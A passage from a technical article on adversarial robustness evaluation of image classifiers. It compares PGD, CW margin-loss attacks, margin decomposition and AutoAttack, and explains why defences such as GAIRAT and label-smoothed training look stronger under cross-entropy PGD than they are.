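| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% | 36.46% |

On the last three networks, margin decomposition lowers accuracy by 21 to 28 points more than PGD does, while CW does no better than PGD. The CW run was probably weak. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was six points higher under CW than under PGD, whereas Croce and Hein found a difference of only about one point between the two losses on a similar network.

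The comparison also mixes the effect of splitting the loss with that of step size, because PGD took fixed steps of 0.8/255 and margin decomposition began with steps of 16/255. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the margin loss on what appears to be the same adversarial interpolation network, and accuracy was 67.0% with steps of 0.8/255 and 57.9% with steps of 16/255. Larger steps therefore explain part of the improvement, but margin decomposition lowered accuracy to 45.1%, so splitting the loss probably helped too.

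Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a common cause. This technique replaces the label "cat" with a mixture that gives every other class a small share. It encourages the network to treat all wrong classes alike, which makes their logits respond less to changes in the image, so the correct class's logit dominates the gradient. In their experiments, adding label smoothing to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain was not real. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both use label smoothing.

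The standard checks for masked gradients do not detect this problem. On four networks with imbalanced gradients, PGD did better than FGSM, as it should, and succeeded on every image when the budget was unlimited. Adversarial images transferred from another network fooled them only 9% to 11% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for PGD. Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random points within the budget for each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and the networks misclassified none of them.

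A more useful check is to run PGD to maximise the strongest wrong class's logit alone. This leaves out the true class's logit, so the attack should normally be weaker than one using the full margin loss. It was weaker on the PGD-trained network but stronger on the four imbalanced networks.

### GAIRAT and unequal training weights

GAIRAT is a defence that the CW column does expose. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced it, gives more weight in training to images close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates closeness by counting the steps that PGD needs to fool the network. If PGD succeeds after $s$ of $S$ steps, the image's weight before rescaling is

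$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2s/S)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that PGD fools at step 3 has a weight of 0.98, and one that it fools at step 7 has a weight of 0.02. An image that withstands all ten steps has almost no weight.

Wang and colleagues compared GAIRAT with other defences on CIFAR-10, training each network five times. Like GAIRAT, their method, MAIL, gives vulnerable images more weight, but it measures vulnerability by the gap between the correct class's probability and the highest other probability. They combined MAIL with PGD training and with TRADES.

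| Defence | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with PGD training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT is almost six points better than ordinary PGD training under the PGD attack, but almost twelve points worse under CW, with nearly the same gap under AutoAttack. On a larger network, it gained 9.3 points under PGD but lost 7.8 under CW and 8.2 under AutoAttack.

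CW also ranked the defences much more accurately than PGD did. Of the eight defences Wang and colleagues tested, the two that ranked highest under PGD came sixth and last under AutoAttack. The rank correlation with AutoAttack is 0.86 for CW and 0.02 for PGD. Eight defences are a small sample, however, and two of them happen to favour CW in this comparison.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports the same pattern for GAIRAT and MAIL, which do better than plain adversarial training under FGSM and PGD but much worse under CW, FMN and AutoAttack. It suggests that both methods reduce the influence of less vulnerable images too much.

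Measurements in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) support this explanation. The paper plots the margin loss for the training images. With ordinary adversarial training, the images formed two groups, one with small leads for the correct class and one with large leads. With GAIRAT and similar methods, they formed a single sharp peak near zero. These methods had reduced the leads of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones.

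A permitted perturbation can erase a small lead. Suppose no logit can change by more than 20 per unit of L-infinity distance. At a budget of 8/255, the gap between two logits can then shrink by at most $40 \times 0.031$, or about 1.25. An image with a lead of 3 is therefore safe, but one with a lead of 1 may not be.

This explains why GAIRAT is weak, but not why PGD with cross-entropy missed the weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) strengthened PGD against GAIRAT by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, whereas running ordinary PGD for 200 steps had barely affected it. The same change made PGD weaker against ordinary adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%.

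Hitaj and colleagues think that multiplying the logits restores a gradient that had become too weak, but this is doubtful because larger logits normally weaken the cross-entropy gradient. A more likely explanation is that GAIRAT's logits are close together, so the cross-entropy gradient is spread across many wrong classes. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8 and eight other classes 0.5 each. The runner-up then has 14% of cross-entropy's total weight on wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 72%, and the gradient then points in nearly the same direction as the margin loss gradient. This would also explain why CW exposed GAIRAT's weakness without any rescaling.

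In the table, GAIRAT's accuracy falls by 21 points between PGD and AutoAttack. Its designers concede that it "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks" and argue that nobody should expect this of a defence trained against one attack. But PGD training also uses only one attack, and its accuracy falls by 4 points. PGD and AutoAttack also search the same set of permitted images, so any error that AutoAttack finds was already there when PGD missed it.

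### Attacks that switch losses during a run

In a results table, the PGD and CW columns come from separate attacks. Antoniou and colleagues alternate between losses within one run of PGD, so that when the attack stops making progress with one loss, switching to another can move the image somewhere new. They found that the alternating attack visited points further apart than PGD with a single loss did.

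The alternating attack beat PGD with a single loss on all 25 networks tested (15 for CIFAR-10, 6 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for ImageNet). On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and no restarts, it also beat each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks individually, though this does not make it stronger than AutoAttack as a whole.

Margin decomposition uses a similar idea, but it switches only once, from part of the margin loss to the full loss. This order worked better than starting with the full loss against the adversarial interpolation network, where the attack succeeded on 45.2% of images rather than 43.2%.

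Alternating between the two losses is a better use of a small computing budget than two separate runs, at least on these networks. However, readers cannot tell from a single score which loss failed. If a table had listed only the alternating attack for the network by Atzmon and colleagues, the figure would have been more accurate, but readers would not have known that cross-entropy was useless on that network.

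### Reading the columns together

When the PGD, CW and AutoAttack columns cover the same network, images and budget, the differences between them are informative.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three within a few points | No sign of masked gradients | TRADES |
| CW far below PGD and close to AutoAttack | Cross-entropy fails, the margin loss works | Atzmon and colleagues |
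| PGD and CW close together, AutoAttack far below | Both losses fail | Sensible adversarial training |
| CW below PGD, AutoAttack far below both | The margin loss helps but still misses many errors | Feature scattering |
| CW below AutoAttack | AutoAttack missed errors, or its run was faulty | Atzmon and colleagues, by 0.2 points |

A CW figure slightly above the PGD figure, as for PGD training, only means that the margin loss was the weaker objective on that network. A CW figure far above the PGD figure is more likely to come from a badly configured attack or a different attack that is also called CW.

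When a results table has no AutoAttack column, close agreement between PGD and CW is ambiguous, as the results for TRADES and sensible adversarial training show. In that case, an unusually high score or the use of label smoothing is a reason to run a targeted attack or margin decomposition.

A CW score below AutoAttack's is a sign of an incomplete evaluation. AutoAttack has no untargeted run with the plain margin loss, so a small gap can occur even when everything has worked. A gap of several points is more suspicious. The researchers may have used fewer images or a different version of the network for one column, or shortened AutoAttack, or the network may give random answers. In every case they should check the setup and combine the results image by image. If they used the same network and images for both columns, the CW score is a better estimate than the AutoAttack score.

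### Whether AutoAttack makes the column redundant

AutoAttack makes the CW column mostly redundant for estimating robustness at one budget. AutoAttack's score was lower than that of Auto-PGD with the margin loss on 27 of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.2 points higher on the other. The margin-loss score was more than five points too high on eight networks, and 37 points too high in the worst case.

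AutoAttack also works well against defences with imbalanced gradients, although it was not designed for them. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with versions of margin decomposition and tested the new combination on 17 defences. It lowered the score for 13 of them, but never by more than 0.4 points.

The choice of targets seems to account for only part of this success. A multi-targeted attack with the margin loss, which tries each wrong class in turn, still left the adversarial interpolation network with 66.3% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 37.5%. Researchers therefore cannot rely on adding targets alone to strengthen a CW column.

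The argument for reporting CW separately is that a single AutoAttack score doesn't show why a defence failed. GAIRAT's score of 33.35% under AutoAttack shows that the defence is weak, and its 39.86% under CW shows that changing the loss is enough to reveal most of that weakness. Publishing the result of each attack inside AutoAttack would provide similar information, but many tables give only the combined score.

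A test that takes little compute is also useful while a defence is under development. Researchers may compare dozens of training settings, and attacking the network with the margin loss after each one would have exposed the problem to GAIRAT's designers long before a full evaluation. The saved compute matters less for a finished network, which must be tested with AutoAttack anyway.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the reliability of fixed sets of attacks as disputed, because new attacks can change how defences rank. Most of the evidence for this concerns networks that face several kinds of perturbation. A CW column at the same L-infinity budget does not address that problem, and an attack under a different norm would be more useful.

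Comparison with older papers is the weakest reason to keep a CW column. Researchers who want a fair comparison can run AutoAttack on the older networks, many of which are public, or look up their scores on RobustBench. A CW column is most informative when the PGD column beside it uses the same number of steps, step size and restarts, because any difference between the two then comes from the loss.
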